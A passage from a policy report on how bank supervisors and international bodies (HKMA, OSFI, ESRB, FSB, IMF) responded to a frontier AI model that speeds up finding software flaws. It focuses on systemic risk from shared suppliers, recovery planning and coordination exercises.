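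Hong Kong's HKMA gave the most specific advice on recovery. It had already recommended a "secure tertiary data backup", a third copy of a bank's data that should survive an attack on the other two. It now told banks without one to reconsider. OSFI asks banks to test their backups but doesn't recommend a third copy. The HKMA was also developing a new way to test how banks recover from a successful break-in and planned a first trial for late 2026.

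The reading list at the end of the ECB's letter includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance, the FS-ISAC advisory and the British joint statement, but not OSFI's April bulletin. The omission fits the idea that OSFI posted the bulletin late or quietly, though the ECB may have thought it added nothing. Crisanto and colleagues cite the bulletin, so it was online by September.

Regulators in Australia and Britain followed with more public findings. *Resilience at frontier AI speed*, by APRA and Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, describes a roundtable where people from the industry said it had to move from awareness to action. In September, Britain's FCA reported that, at several companies it had reviewed, the discovery of flaws was speeding up faster than the companies' ability to respond.

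### How one flaw could hit many banks

Most of the advice so far concerns what each bank should do for itself. International bodies were more worried about many banks failing together.

The IMF paper *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main danger is an increase in the scale and speed of attacks, more than any new kind of attack. Banks use the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source code, so a flaw in one of these affects many banks.

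Sharing software can make banks much more likely to suffer break-ins at the same time. Suppose each of ten banks has a 1% chance of a serious break-in in any month. If the break-ins are unrelated, three or more banks will have one in the same month about once every 730 years. Now suppose the 1% risk comes entirely from a flaw in software that all ten share, and that attackers who find it break into all of them. Three or more banks will then have a break-in in the same month about once every eight years.

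Each bank's risk is 1% a month in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference. Real banks are between these two cases, because they share some software but configure and protect it differently.

Banks shared software long before Mythos, but they were protected by the amount of skilled work needed to attack many of them at once. Attackers had to find a flaw, write an exploit and adapt it to each bank's systems. While they were busy with the first bank, the others could learn of the attack and patch. The ESRB writes that financial stability relies on attacks "rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping". If a model can do most of the work, attackers can hit the second bank before anyone has warned it.

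Adrian and colleagues distinguish between sharing a technology and sharing a supplier. Banks that run their own copies of a flawed program can each protect themselves by patching quickly. But if they all depend on one cloud company and attackers shut it down, patching won't help, and the banks need another supplier or a way to keep working without one.

### How good is the evidence?

There is good evidence that shared technology can fail in many places at once. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty update to widely used security software crashed computers around the world. It reports estimates that the incident cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. Adrian and colleagues mention payment system outages at the Bank of England in 2023 and the ECB in 2025. But none of these was an attack, and the ESRB says most cyber incidents in finance have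 affected only individual institutions.

Crisanto and colleagues describe the nearest real case of one attacker using AI against many organisations. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with a lot of help from Claude and an OpenAI model, stole more than 150 gigabytes of data, and could process as much information as a team of analysts. This supports the claim that AI reduces the number of people needed for an attack. It is weaker evidence for simultaneous failures, because the campaign took weeks, the attacker got into several victims by hand, and ordinary precautions such as patching could have stopped much of it.

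Sharing suppliers also has advantages. Microsoft can protect thousands of banks with one patch, and several of the biggest suppliers had Mythos months before ordinary banks could use it. The ESRB expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. It expects attackers to benefit more in the short to medium term, mostly because banks have to test changes, wait for suppliers and keep old systems running.

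The CrowdStrike incident also suggests a problem with the authorities' advice. If every bank installs an urgent patch within hours, a bad patch could bring them all down before anyone notices the fault. Some banks now patch later than others, which is dangerous when attackers are quick but lets the later banks learn from the earlier ones. Banks could keep some of this benefit by trying each patch on a small part of their systems first and telling one another quickly when something breaks.

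### What authorities would have to do together

The ESRB's board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB concluded that no "fully effective mitigation framework" existed for failures at many institutions at once. No single bank can solve this problem, and neither can OSFI, because many important suppliers are foreign companies that it does not supervise.

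The ESRB's July note refers to policy options but has no section on them. Its recommendations are in the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), which it adopted on 25 June and published on 7 July. It wanted authorities to:

- Reflect the risk in their supervision, and consider closer coordination alongside existing tests.
- Make sure that payment and settlement systems, which banks cannot easily replace, are well protected.
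- Make sure that boards are committed to dealing with the risk and invest accordingly.
- Help the EU get timely access to new frontier models, without limiting it to certain countries or kinds of institution.

The ESRB worried that institutions with access to Mythos would gain an advantage over those without it, and that the weakest institutions could endanger the rest. Its warning is also relevant to Canada, where no bank was publicly known to have Mythos in the spring. In the mildest of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminals mostly attack smaller banks, other smaller financial companies and crypto businesses, and one bank fails. The ESRB did not estimate the scenario's probability, but smaller institutions may be attacked first.

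Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), made the argument in a letter to the G20 at the end of August. As quoted by Martin, he asked financial institutions and technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He wanted them to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding everything on empty machines. Britain's official list of national risks includes an attack that overwrites financial data so thoroughly that restoring the systems takes years. Customers who no longer trusted their account balances might then withdraw their money from healthy banks too.

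Bailey also wanted governments to address the models themselves, and FSB (2026) reports that he called for steps to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority. Bank supervisors have little power over this. OSFI, for example, can ask banks to prepare for the next model but cannot tell Anthropic when to release it.

Adrian and colleagues put more weight on limiting the damage from a successful attack. They recommend segmenting networks and restricting access, as OSFI did in April. They argue that public intervention is necessary because a bank may have less reason to invest in its security than society does. This argument supports the minimum standards that Peter Routledge, OSFI's head, was considering in October.

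### How much the authorities agreed

In their September paper, Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities were "converging on a pragmatic response". They were mostly not writing special rules for AI-driven attacks. They were asking banks to do what existing rules already required, but faster. The paper finds agreement on several points:

- Boards should treat cyber risk as their own responsibility and be able to make decisions quickly.
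- Periodic scans and scheduled patches are no longer enough.
- Banks should expect some attacks to succeed and practise recovering from them.
- Banks should look for suppliers that many institutions share. In June APRA added the danger that a foreign government's decision could cut off an AI service, which was also Prime Minister Carney's worry that month.
- Authorities, banks and technology companies should share information. Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore all set up groups for this.
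- Requirements should depend on an institution's size and complexity.

The authorities largely agreed on what banks should do, but not on whether to make banks prove they were doing it. The paper counts speeches, a press conference, optional advice and the ECB's letter all as "policy responses".

The paper has little on Canada, and some of it is misleading. Crisanto and colleagues write that OSFI "expects" institutions to give boards timely information about how faster threats could affect their defences, but OSFI listed this among measures institutions "can consider". The paper's table of responses to Mythos Preview also includes an OSFI framework for responsible AI, which came out of workshops held before Anthropic announced the model. The table lists both OSFI bulletins but leaves out the April email, although Reuters had reported on it in July.

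Crisanto and colleagues recommend that authorities apply existing international standards with more urgency. They want better maps of which suppliers matter most, tests that include those suppliers, contracts that give banks access to information, and credible plans for leaving a supplier. They also want supervisors to invest in their own expertise. For AI agents, they recommend much the same controls as OSFI did in July.

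Their view that existing standards provide a "solid foundation" is more optimistic than the ESRB's. Both could be right, because a bank that followed the standards well would be much safer, but a failure at a shared supplier could still hurt it. Many organisations, however, do not follow the standards well. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding that organisations fully repaired only 26% of a US government agency's list of critical flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. If banks are similar, setting a deadline and having a supervisor check the result may achieve more than another request to hurry.

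### The G7 exercise

On 18 May, the G7's group of financial cyber experts completed an exercise simulating a large cyberattack across all seven countries. It involved finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities. The Bank of Canada announced the exercise in July (Bank of Canada, 2026).

The scenario fits Bailey's later warning about simultaneous disruption, but the announcement does not mention AI or shared software. The exercise ended less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so its organisers had probably designed it earlier. It tested how authorities coordinate and communicate, which would matter in any large attack, but not how quickly banks can patch or rebuild their systems.

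The announcement gives no results and does not list the Canadian participants, though OSFI, as the country's bank supervisor, would be an obvious one. The group has adopted a long-term plan to hold such exercises more often. A future exercise could test whether the authorities can cope with a week-long outage at a supplier used by banks in all seven countries.
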